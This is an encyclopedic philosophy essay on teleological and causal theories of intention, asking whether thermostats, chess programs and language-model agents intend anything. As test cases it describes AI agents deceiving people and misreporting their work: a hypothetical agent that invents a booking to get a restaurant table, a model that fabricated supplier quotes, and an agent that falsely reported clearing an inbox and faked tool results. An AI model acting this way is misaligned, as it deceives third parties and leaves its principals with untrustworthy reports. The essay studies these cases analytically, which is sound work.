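# Teleological accounts of intention, and whether goal-directed machines intend anything

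## Intention, purpose and the machines in question

On a teleological account of intention, to intend an end is to direct behaviour or effort at it. The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Most philosophers of action instead think that an intention is a state of mind that causes behaviour. For human beings the two views usually lead to the same conclusion, since someone who runs for a bus both has the state of mind and directs her effort at catching the bus. They can lead to different conclusions about machines, because thermostats, chess programs and language models (neural networks that learn to continue text) all behave in ways that tend towards some result, but philosophers dispute whether any of them has a state of mind.

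### A table for four

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to finish a task over repeated steps. Suppose a user asks one to book a restaurant table for four on Friday at eight. The agent writes to the restaurant, and the manager replies that it is full. The agent writes back that the user booked by telephone last week, though the user never booked anything. The manager apologises and finds a table, and the agent reports success. Did the agent intend to mislead the manager?

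The case is realistic enough. In September 2026, Booking.com launched an agent that books restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). In a simulated business, the model Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes while negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In everyday talk, people already treat such conduct as intentional. In *AI's original sin is written into its training* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that AI "has been lying to humans quite a bit", and people ordinarily take a liar to intend something.

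The wording of the message doesn't show whether the agent intended to mislead the manager. The agent may have worked out that a manager who believes a booking was lost will make room, and written the sentence for that reason, which seems as clear a case of intending to mislead as any. Or it may have misread an old email and treated the booking as real, in which case it made a mistake. A harder case is one where training left the model with a habit of producing such sentences in similar situations because they got results, although nothing in the model works out what this manager will believe. People who think of intentions as mental states will probably find no intention in that case, but those who think intention depends on what behaviour is for may answer that the sentence is there to mislead managers, and that this is enough.

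Reading an agent's reasoning does not always help determine what it intended. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents argued for giving a person called Alice one task rather than another, and some made false claims, such as that she would be very well prepared for it. The models wrote out their reasoning before sending a message, and 20 times that reasoning acknowledged a false claim. In 18 of these cases the agent then argued the doubt away, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the claim as true. When that happens, what began as a move toward deception ends up close to an honest error. Instructing agents in one of the prompts never to lie on Alice's behalf did not lower the rate of false claims.

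### Three forms of intention

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe divided the subject into three parts. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler decides on Monday to write to her landlord on Friday. For four days she does nothing about it, yet she intends to write. This is *prospective intention*, an intention to do something later. When she types the letter on Friday, her typing is an *intentional action*. She is typing in order to finish the letter, and she wants to finish it in order to get the landlord to repair the boiler. These further ends are her *intention-with-which*.

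Anscombe identified intentional actions as those open to the question "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that asks for a reason. The tenant can answer "to get the boiler repaired", or even "for no particular reason", and her action still counts as intentional. If she answers "I didn't know I was doing that", she rejects the question. The same action can be open to the question under one description but not another. The tenant does not know that her typing is also waking the baby next door, so she is typing intentionally but not waking the baby intentionally. In the restaurant case, "sending the manager a message" and "misleading the manager" likewise describe a single event, and the dispute concerns only the misleading.

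Anscombe proposed a testable condition for intention-with-which. Someone who does P in order that Q must treat "but if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If the tenant accepts that letters only make her landlord more stubborn and keeps typing anyway, she is typing for some other end, perhaps to have a record. A similar test for the agent would add a note to its instructions that this restaurant checks its call log and turns away anyone who invents a booking. If the agent still writes the false sentence, it is hard to maintain that it did so in order to get the table. The test is rough, since the agent might fail to use the note.

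Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" is merely ambiguous between these uses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats finding what unites them as the main task of the field. Philosophers usually take one form as basic and explain the others through it. This choice matters for machines because, if prospective intention is basic, one has to ask whether a machine can settle in advance what it will do, whereas if intention-with-which is basic, one can begin with what the machine is doing now and for what purpose.

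### What intention is not

Philosophers also use the word "intentionality" for something broader, the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, but a person can hold it without intending anything. "Intention" and "intentionality" are easy to confuse in discussions of AI, because there is decent evidence of aboutness in networks that show no sign of intending. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Researchers recovered the board position with a probe, a small classifier that reads information off a network's internal activations. When they altered the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to suit the altered board. Its inner states are therefore plausibly about the board, but there is no evidence that it plays out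 sequences of moves to find a way to win.

Desire is closer to intention but still differs from it. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, in Donald Davidson's example, without ever coming close to intending it. With a more ordinary desire, someone can want clean teeth, know that this takes a trip to the dentist, and still stay at home until she forms an intention to go. Michael Bratman built his planning account on this difference. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that settles what to do and constrains further planning, so someone who intends to see the dentist at ten stops considering other things to do at ten.

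A function is what a thing is for. The heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart does not intend to pump it. Anyone who explains intention through function therefore has to say what the heart lacks, or accept that function is only part of the explanation.

### Two pictures of intending, and three kinds of teleology

Causalism, the orthodox view, holds that an action is intentional because mental states cause it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* calls it possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. Its modern pioneer was Davidson, who changed his mind about intention over the course of the papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In 1963 Davidson argued that whoever acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a want, a sense of duty, a passing fancy) and a belief that her action is of that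 kind, and that this pair causes the action. He did not treat intentions as additional mental states. To say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother was to redescribe his going in terms of the reasons for it. By 1978 Davidson was considering someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has not even bought a nail, so there is no action to redescribe. Once we accept this "pure intending", we also find it within ordinary actions, because a person who has written only the "a" of "action" intends to write the rest much as she intended to write the whole word a moment earlier. Davidson now took intending to be the basic notion, and identified it with an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Hossein Khani (2021), in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads this as giving up the earlier reduction and treating intention as a state in its own right. In the version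 that later became standard, desire and belief together cause an intention, and the intention causes the bodily movement.

The teleological alternative explains the tenant's typing by stating what she is typing in order to achieve. Philosophers such as George Wilson and Carl Ginet treat this relation between an action and its goal as basic, whereas a causalist would analyse it as the effect of a mental state. On the teleological view, for the tenant to intend to get the boiler repaired is for her effort to be directed at its repair. This fits Friday better than Monday, when she is not yet making any effort. The view also has to meet a challenge from Davidson. If the tenant had two good reasons to write and acted on only one of them, a teleologist must explain what distinguishes that reason, if not that it caused her to write.

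Wilson and Ginet represent only one kind of teleological view. Some writers define purpose by observable behaviour, and count a system as purposive if it keeps bringing about a result and corrects its course when something interferes. Others say that a thing's purpose is the effect for which evolution, training or a designer selected it. On views like Wilson's, acting for an end cannot be reduced to either of these. In the restaurant case, a behavioural theorist would vary the manager's replies and watch whether the agent adapts its story, while a theorist of function would want to know which messages earned reward in training. An irreducibilist might accept both results as good evidence that the agent acted for an end, but would deny that acting for an end consists in either.

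### How a language model becomes an agent

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next, P(next token | all earlier tokens). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. Training runs this computation on real text and adjusts the weights to make the token that follows more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

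The first stage of training uses trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may well write more questions, as if continuing a page of homework. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of prompts with good answers, then on people's rankings of its responses, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. For the most advanced models, they add a stage that teaches the model to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

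An agent is a language model run in a loop by a surrounding program, which gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a booking system. The model only produces tokens, but when they form a request in the right format, the program carries it out, for example by sending an email. The program then adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or reaches a step limit.

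Learning by predicting tokens does not rule out having goals. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system that learned this way only ever predicts tokens, and so can have no goals. The inference overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. For example, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced animals that hunt, build and hide. Rejecting the inference does not show that language models have goals.

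### Four test cases

The theories are easiest to compare on a fixed set of examples.

A *thermostat* set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If someone opens a window, it compensates. It has one measurement and one response, and someone else chose the temperature it maintains. Its purpose is what philosophers call a derived purpose, one that a thing has only because a designer, deployer or user has it.

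A classical *chess program* examines sequences of possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. It adjusts its means after every reply from the opponent but keeps the same end. Unlike a thermostat, it also represents positions that do not exist yet. A machine may not need explicit search to do this, since one network with the same general design as a language model turned out to look several moves ahead after being trained on chess.

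Another case is a *chat model answering a factual question*. Someone asks what year a bridge opened, and the model replies "1932". The exchange takes one step, with no obstacle to overcome and no second attempt, so there is little behaviour from which to infer a goal. The model might be informing the person, producing the sort of answer that raters liked, or continuing a text in the most likely way, and when the answer is correct, all three would produce the same reply.

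The last case is a *language-model agent pursuing a task over many steps*, as in the restaurant example. It meets refusals and tries other means, which gives an observer far more evidence. But some of its behaviour is difficult to fit to any end. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests that allows agents up to 60 turns, includes a task of clearing out a Gmail account. One model used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another task, a model wrote what looked like results from its tools, including return numbers for Amazon orders, while the real tools were recording errors. The false report about the inbox did not help to clear it, but may have served the different end of appearing to have finished. Alternatively, the model may have written it only because such transcripts usually end with a report of success.

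## Purposive behaviour defined by feedback and by its consequences

Some scientists and philosophers have tried to define purposive behaviour, meaning behaviour organised to bring about a result, without mentioning a mind. If such a definition works, an observer can find out whether a thermostat or an AI agent has a goal without first deciding whether it thinks.

### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

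The most influential attempt grew out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which applied one method of study to machines, animals and people. The method was to examine how an object changes its surroundings and how outside events change the object, without considering the object's inner structure.

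"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is *active* when the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively because its energy came from the thrower. Active behaviour may be *purposeful* or random. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use *feedback*, meaning signals from the goal that correct the behaviour as it happens. A torpedo that homes on a ship corrects its course all the way, whereas a frog's strike at a fly is over before any such signal could reach the frog's muscles. Behaviour with feedback may also be *predictive*. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is about to be.

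Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a target-seeking torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement isn't purposeful because it has no final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, since someone can fire it at nothing in particular. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague, but they kept the concept because of how voluntary action works. Someone who wants a drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract.

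In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology in this sense does not require a future cause. In a target-seeking torpedo, the present gap between its heading and the direction of its target moves the rudder, and the later collision plays no part.

### How a torpedo homes

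Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose, and a ship lies 20 degrees to its left, so the engine noise is louder in the left microphone. A circuit converts the difference in loudness into a movement of the rudder, the torpedo turns left, and the difference shrinks. If the ship changes course, a new difference appears and the same process reduces it. The feedback is negative because the torpedo's turning reduces the signal that made it turn.

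A simplified calculation shows how this can go wrong. Let each correction remove a fraction *g* of the error, so that

new error = (1 − *g*) × old error.

With *g* = 0.5, an error of 20 degrees becomes 10, then 5, then 2.5. With *g* = 2.5, the same error becomes −30, then 45, then −67.5, and the torpedo swings further off course each time. The error shrinks towards zero only if *g* is between 0 and 2.

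Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a machine that overshoots in this way with patients with cerebellar disease. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement. This was an impressive result for the method because one analysis covered the same failure in a machine and in a person.

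But the overshooting machine is also a problem for their definition of purpose, because it never reaches the final condition that is supposed to be its goal. They introduced the example by saying that someone had designed the machine to hit a moving light. That identifies the goal, but only by appealing to the designer's purpose, which the definition was meant to do without.

### Richard Taylor's objections

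In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to almost every term in the essay. He pointed out that a still object would "behave" as long as things moved around it. He also noticed that the essay never defines "correlation". He took the definition to need the word's ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

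On that reading, the definition is far too broad. A firework supplies its own energy and may end in a definite spatial relation to a greenhouse, but reaching that position is not its goal. The definition does not distinguish a goal from any state in which a process happens to end. Taylor suspected that people identify the goal of an inanimate process only by tacitly referring to human purposes.

He also raised the case of missing goals, as Tugby notes in *Teleology*. Someone searches a drawer for her keys, which are in the car. Her search has a goal, but there are no keys in the drawer to send her signals, and she will never reach the final condition of having found them there. Such cases are common, since people look for lost things in the wrong place every day.

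Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in the original essay. They now treated purposefulness as a matter of degree, which an observer can test by putting the system in different situations. They were willing to count even very simple things as purposeful, such as a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. To the suggestion that a machine's goals are really its designer's, they answered that a weapon might hunt down people its designer never meant it to kill. They also imagined a car following a man, in a passage Gary Cziko quotes in *The Things We Do*, and asked what difference it would make to the analysis whether a human driver or a mechanism was steering.

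The weapon is a good example, and it shows that a designer's intention cannot fully explain what a machine is doing. The car is also persuasive, but partly because the man it follows is actually there, and an observer can see the car turn whenever he does. Neither example helps with the case of the keys. Taylor's own account explained purposive behaviour by belief and desire, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him. This account easily covers the keys, since the woman believes they are in the drawer, but it no longer defines purpose without reference to a mind.

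### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel looked for a better behavioural criterion for having a goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sums up their answer in two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course.

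A homing torpedo meets both conditions. In an example from *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020), the sound of passing whales draws the torpedo off course, and it turns back towards its target ship once they have gone. It can also find the ship whether it is launched from the south or the west. The firework meets neither condition, because it comes down somewhere else if someone lets it off in the next street.

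Nagel defined the idea more formally for a system *S*, a state *G* that it can be in, and the parts of *S* whose condition affects whether it is in *G*. *S* is "directively organised" towards *G* if, when one of these parts changes in a way that would by itself take *S* out of *G*, the others change in ways that keep *S* in *G* or bring it back. For example, a person who steps into the cold loses heat through the skin, which alone would lower her temperature, but she starts to shiver and her temperature stays near 37 degrees. The wider the range of changes a system can make up for, the more directively organised it is.

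The standard counterexample is a marble in a bowl. It ends up at the bottom whether it is pushed left or right or dropped in near the rim. Its behaviour seems both plastic and persistent, but few people would say it has a goal.

Nagel answered by requiring the relevant parts to be independent of one another. He compared the marble with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of weighted arms spins faster and spreads outwards, which reduces the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so their coordination depends on the connection between them. No one can disconnect the marble's position from the force that pulls it back, because the laws of motion tie the two together. Other writers exclude the marble because it has no negative feedback mechanism, and so nothing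 to detect its distance from the bottom.

Tugby wonders whether the marble needs to be excluded at all, since it could have very little goal-directedness if goal-directedness comes in degrees. Lee and McShea also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and they measured it in bacteria swimming towards food and in a person following a heat gradient. They found that persistence and plasticity vary partly independently, and they set no score above which a system counts as having a goal. This is a reasonable way to compare bacteria, but it makes the concept less useful for deciding what a machine intends, because if a marble has a goal to some small degree, learning that an AI agent has one to some degree tells us very little.

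### The cat and the empty mousehole

Goals that are never reached pose a harder problem than the marble does. Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The crouching does not lead to a mouse by any path, let alone by several, so it is unclear what makes it true that the cat is after a mouse rather than a bird.

One reply is that if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased and caught it. Tugby gives a counterexample in which the cat is after a mouse all along, but just as one appears, the owner puts down some salmon and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Adding "provided that the cat's goal does not change" puts the word "goal" into the definition of a goal. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" is no better if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, since the claim then becomes "the cat catches the mouse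 unless something makes it not catch the mouse".

Scheffler, by contrast, objects that the test leads us to attribute too many goals. The cat crouching at the hole would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the test implies that it already had the goal of getting cream, which it did not.

Frederick Adams tried a different repair, requiring a system with a goal to contain a representation of that goal. A thermostat's dial, for instance, may represent 20 degrees even when the boiler is broken and the room is freezing, so the account correctly allows a system to have a goal it fails to reach. Tugby objects that it is a stretch to say that a dial literally represents anything to the thermostat, and in the cat's case the representation looks very much like a mental state. Tugby prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real property of the cat that explains what it would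 do, instead of defining the property in terms of what the cat would do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds conceptual problems for AI agents too, both in behavioural tests for goals and in searches for goals inside a model.

### Behaviour that occurs because of its consequences

In 1976 Larry Wright proposed a definition that concerns why the behaviour happens:

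*S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Koons (1998) attributes the same two conditions to Charles Taylor's *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). (Charles Taylor is not the Richard Taylor who criticised Wiener.)

The second condition restores the difference between a goal and a mere effect. In *Goals and targets*, Stephen Butterfill imagines swinging a small girl around, which makes her laugh and also breaks a vase. Swinging a child in a cramped room may well tend to break vases. But he swings her because it tends to make her laugh, not because it tends to break things, so only the laughter is his goal.

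Wright's definition also rightly implies that the marble does not roll down in order to reach the bottom of the bowl. If someone drills a hole there for the marble to drop through, rolling down no longer tends to bring it to rest at the bottom, yet it rolls down exactly as before. By contrast, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food goes on pressing for a while after the experimenter disconnects the lever, and then stops. The rat pressed because pressing had tended to produce food in the past, so food it has not yet received does not have to cause the pressing.

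Still, a process without a purpose can meet both conditions. A bonfire tends to dry the damp logs around it, and it keeps burning because it tends to dry them. The formula therefore wrongly classifies the fire as burning for the sake of dry logs.

The definition also leaves out behaviour that plainly has a goal. Lowell Nissen, in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), objected that it cannot account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. An alchemist trying to make the philosopher's stone is an extreme case, because nothing he does tends to produce it. Nissen also denied that intentional human action fits the second condition. Someone who takes a useless cold remedy does so because she *believes* it tends to cure colds, and she would have exactly the same reason if it worked. This seems right, and it means Wright's formula is weakest for people,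 whose behaviour depends on what they expect to happen even when they are wrong.

### The four test cases

A thermostat has a goal on the 1943 definition because negative feedback controls it, though it makes no predictions. It is also slightly plastic and persistent. But its goal is not obvious. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets colder, so the thermostat's behaviour fits the goal of keeping the sensor at 20 degrees better than that of keeping the room at 20 degrees. We say that its goal is a warm room because that is what we want from it. Wright's second condition raises the same difficulty, because the thermostat would switch the heating on in a cold room even if the radiators were empty. The heating's effect on the room explains the thermostat's behaviour only in the sense that people built and installed the thermostat to produce that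 effect.

Some recent writers would exclude it. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) revives the feedback approach but requires, among other things, that a system be able to adapt through learning and have enough internal variety to cope with the disturbances it meets.

A chess program can reach checkmate by an enormous number of routes. Against a much stronger opponent it may lose every game, and its record alone doesn't show that it was trying to win. But an observer can look inside the program, and the scores it gives to positions are a much better candidate for a represented goal than a thermostat's dial. The program also comes close to meeting Wright's second condition, since it plays a move because its search found that the move leads to good positions. When the search misjudges a sacrifice, however, the program plays the losing move for the same reason. So the program's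 estimate of the consequences explains the move, much as the woman's belief explains why she took the remedy.

A chat model that answers "1932" is more like the frog striking at a fly. It gets some feedback, because it reads its own earlier words as it writes, but that loop runs through its text and not through the world. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* denies that models used in this way have the kind of loop that agency needs. One could test for plasticity by asking about the bridge in several different ways. If the model says "1932" every time, its answer is stable, but this doesn't show whether the model gives it because it is true or because it is expected. Questions whose popular answer is false would separate these possibilities a little better. A true answer to such a question would be some evidence that the model was giving the answer because it is true. Repeating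 the popular mistake would show little, since a sincere person who had learned the mistake would do the same.

The *language-model agent* in the restaurant case fits these definitions much better. The manager's refusal works as an error signal, the second message responds to it, and the agent could presumably get a table by other routes too, so on most of these definitions getting the table is its goal. It is less clear whether misleading the manager is also a goal, because the manager's false belief might be like the laughter or like the vase. By Wright's formula, the agent wrote the sentence for the sake of that belief only if it wrote it because such sentences tend to mislead. One test is to give the agent an online form with a comments box that, according to its instructions, nobody reads. If the agent invents an earlier booking just as often on the form, it probably doesn't do so for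 the sake of giving anyone a false belief.

The agent that failed to clear a Gmail inbox and reported success fits these definitions less well, because it did not persist until the inbox was empty. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require genuinely teleological behaviour to end in a way that makes sense given the goal, for example because the system registers success or coherently gives up. The agent did neither when it falsely reported success, so it is hard to maintain that its behaviour was directed at clearing the inbox, at least by the end of the run.

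### Having a goal without intending it

Even when one of these definitions correctly identifies a goal, nobody may intend that goal. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, separates the functions that behaviour serves from the goals that an agent represents, and treats intentions as only one kind of represented goal. Someone who is anxious in company may keep declining invitations because declining brings relief. This meets both of Wright's conditions, but on Castelfranchi's view relief need not be her aim, and she may not even notice that it sustains the habit. Routine actions are similar. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light, but after some years she stops without deciding to, while still adjusting her braking to the car in front.

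A person can also intend something without any purposive behaviour for an observer to test. A tenant may intend on Monday, for example, to write to her landlord on Friday. Her intention isn't captured by saying that she would write if Friday came and the boiler were still broken, because she may change her mind by Friday and would still have intended on Monday to write. The claim about the cat has the same weakness.

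## Intention as effort directed at an end

Neither feedback nor past consequences explain very well why a woman searching an empty drawer is looking for her keys. Some philosophers instead leave the idea of acting for an end undefined, and try to explain intention in terms of statements such as "she is opening the drawer in order to find her keys".

### Building intentional action from "in order to"

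George Wilson (1989) and Carl Ginet (1990) both explain intentional action in this way. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson’s teleological alternative to causalism*, lists several statements that Wilson treats as roughly equivalent. If a tenant types in order to finish a letter, then she types for the purpose of finishing it, in typing she intends to finish it, and she types with the intention of finishing it. So anyone who understands "in order to" already understands intention-with-which, the further end for which someone acts. The simplest way to get from there to intentional action is this:

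*S* does *A* intentionally if and only if there is some *B* such that *S* does *A* in order to do *B*.

Idle actions are a counterexample to the definition. Someone may intentionally cross her arms during a talk for no particular reason. Actions done for their own sake are another counterexample. A man chops onions to make soup, makes the soup to give his friends dinner, and gives them dinner just because he likes to. The definition absurdly implies that he chops the onions intentionally but doesn't give the dinner intentionally.

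Wilson and Ginet therefore use a different form:

*S* does *A* intentionally if and only if *S* intends, of something she is doing, that it promote or constitute her doing *A*.

The word "constitute" lets the account avoid the counterexamples. The woman at the talk intends the movement she is making to be a crossing of her arms, and she needs no further end. Philosophers call such an intention *de re*, Latin for "about the thing", because it concerns one particular piece of behaviour. Speaks illustrates why this matters with someone who wants to be on time for class and believes that getting up early will achieve this, but gets up early for some other reason. Her belief is about getting up early in general, so it doesn't connect her desire with what she did this morning, as an intention about that particular act would.

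Ginet's own example has two competing reasons. A woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is asleep. She wants the glasses. She would also like to wake him for company, though she knows he needs the sleep. She goes in, believing that this will both get her the glasses and wake him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, Ginet holds that she goes in because she wants her glasses if

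1. she wanted them before she went in, and
2. as she goes in, she remembers that desire and intends, of her going in, that it help to satisfy it.

If she has no such intention about her desire for company, she does not go in to wake him, even though she expects to.

The second condition seems too demanding, because it requires her to have an intention about one of her own desires when she may be thinking only about her glasses. That intention presumably has its own reason, and explaining that reason in the same way would require a further intention, and so on. Wilson's version avoids at least the first problem, because he says only that she directed her going in at getting the glasses. When we add that she went in because she wanted them, we name the end at which she directed her action, not a cause.

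Causalists such as Alfred Mele object that the woman could have an intention of this sort while something else caused her to go in. Wilson can answer that this misreads him. On his account, for her to intend her action to get her the glasses is just for her to direct it at getting them, not to have an accompanying mental state that might or might not affect the action. This is a fair answer, but it makes the whole account depend on what directing is.

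### What counts as effort

Harry Frankfurt (1978) objected that causal theories identify action by what happened before a movement, when they should look at whether the agent guides the movement as it happens. His example is a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements serve to take it from one place to another. If a child moved the legs in the same pattern by pulling threads tied to them, the spider would not be walking.

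A person can guide something without constantly correcting it. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the controls for a minute, but she is still guiding the car if she would brake for a child in the road. However, a person does not guide every useful adjustment her body makes. When the light fades, her pupils widen and help her see, but she does not guide that change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is difficult to say what makes guidance direct. A woman with a paralysed left arm can push it along a path with her right arm. She controls where both arms go, but she performs only the movement of the right arm, and the movement of the left is an effect of what she does. One might say that her intention controls the right arm without any other action in between. But she moves her right arm by contracting muscles, and if contracting them is also an action, there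 is an action in between here too.

Jennifer Hornsby and Brian O'Shaughnessy base a different account of effort on trying. In an old argument for this view, a blindfolded woman is asked to raise her arm, which has become paralysed without her knowledge. When she takes off the blindfold, she is surprised to see that her arm has not moved. It seems that she tried to raise it. Since she could not tell from the inside that she had failed, the argument goes, she must also try when she succeeds. For Hornsby, this trying is the action itself, and it causes the arm to rise much as raising an arm to a switch causes a light to come on. O'Shaughnessy regards tryings as "primitive elements of animal consciousness". If effort is trying in his sense, an unconscious machine cannot make any.

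On a less demanding reading, "She tried to turn on the light" means only that she did something directed at turning it on. Ordinarily that would be pressing a switch, but for the paralysed woman it may have been only activity in her brain. On this reading, trying is not a special mental event, so a machine without consciousness could try. But it would then be circular to use trying to explain what it is to direct behaviour at an end.

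The feeling of making an effort is not a reliable sign of action either. Ginet thinks the simplest actions have a distinctive feel, in which it seems to the agent that she is directly making something happen. But he accepts that a scientist could produce this feel by stimulating the brain of someone who had no relevant desire or intention. That person would hardly be acting. People also do many things without noticing any such feeling, as when someone lets go of a sweet wrapper while talking.

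Guidance therefore seems the most useful sense of "effort" here, although it includes very simple creatures. Frankfurt's spider acts in a much weaker sense than a person who has considered her options and chosen one. In *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, Huoranszki (2023) goes further and says that spiders and bees act intentionally. He finds it incredible that they must first represent what they want, and suspects that philosophers would believe this only because their theory of intention requires it.

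### Which goal makes sense of the behaviour?

Even if we know that someone is directing her behaviour at an end, we still have to work out which end it is. Sehon (2005), in *Teleological Realism*, argues that ordinary explanations of action state a purpose and do not name a cause, and he has a theory of how we find the purpose. We look for the account of a person on which she comes out as rational as possible. Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, divides this into two principles:

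- **R1:** Agents "act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals".
- **R2:** Agents "have goals that are of value".

Both principles include the qualification "given the agent's circumstances, epistemic situation, and intentional states". An agent's epistemic situation is roughly what she knows or has reason to believe, and her intentional states include her beliefs and desires.

Sehon illustrates them with a girl called Josephine. A friend has come to ask her out to play, her father tells her that her shoes are upstairs, and she runs upstairs. Going upstairs is a good way to get her shoes, and she has an obvious reason to want them. It also seems she would have run to the kitchen if she had thought the shoes were there. If she comes back with a toy and no shoes, and says she didn't hear her father, we conclude that she went up for the toy. We do not conclude that she went upstairs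 to get to France, or in the hope of becoming Pope. Those explanations would fit everything she did if her beliefs and desires were strange enough, but they would make her much less rational than we need to suppose she is.

The same method shows which movements have no goal. Sehon blushes when someone tells an embarrassing story about him, but blushing achieves nothing he values. Even if it was useful once, he would still have blushed if it weren't. Sehon therefore considers what a person would do in slightly different circumstances, as well as what she actually does.

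On this account, having a goal comes in degrees. Sehon describes someone with a genetic condition that makes her ravenously hungry, who eats a bag of biscuits although she knows she will regret it. Eating them to satisfy her hunger makes some sense, but less than going upstairs for shoes, because she would have eaten them almost whatever the consequences. This scale differs from persistence, since she might overcome any number of obstacles to get the biscuits while acting less rationally.

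Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, objects that many intentional actions have no goal beyond themselves. In his example, he waves at a friend across the street because she waved at him, not in order to bring anything about. He accepts that he intended his movement to be a wave, but he thinks this describes what he did and doesn't explain why he did it. The objection seems right about explanation, since "because she waved at me" gives a reason and not a purpose. It is a much weaker objection to the account of intention, because Stoutland accepts almost exactly what Wilson and Ginet require, which is that he intended, of the movement of his arm, that it constitute waving.

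### Intending as being under way

Anscombe saw no sharp line between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to "Why are you doing that?" A woman filling a kettle can answer "I'm making tea" or "I'm going to make tea", and it hardly matters which. Michael Thompson developed this into the view that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have barely begun.

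The view relies on the fact that verbs like "is crossing" describe something incomplete. "He is crossing the road" can be true when very little of the crossing has happened, and when he never gets across because a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. People even say "she's visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has done anything about it.

Thompson's favourite explanations cite one action to explain another. For example, a cook is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette. Making the omelette is a larger activity that includes breaking the eggs, not an earlier event that causes him to break them. Brian McLaughlin (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the cook breaks the eggs for the purpose of making an omelette, then breaking them is at least part of his attempt to make one. Since nothing can cause a part of itself, the attempt cannot cause him to break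 the eggs.

Thompson also points out that we can replace "is doing" with "intends to do" in these explanations. If the cook is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, he is also breaking them because he intends to make one. He may intend to buy butter for the same reason. If intending to do something is a way of being in the middle of doing it, we should expect all these explanations to go together. The view also explains why we intend to *do* things. I can hope that it will rain, but I intend to go home, which is something a person can be in the middle of doing.

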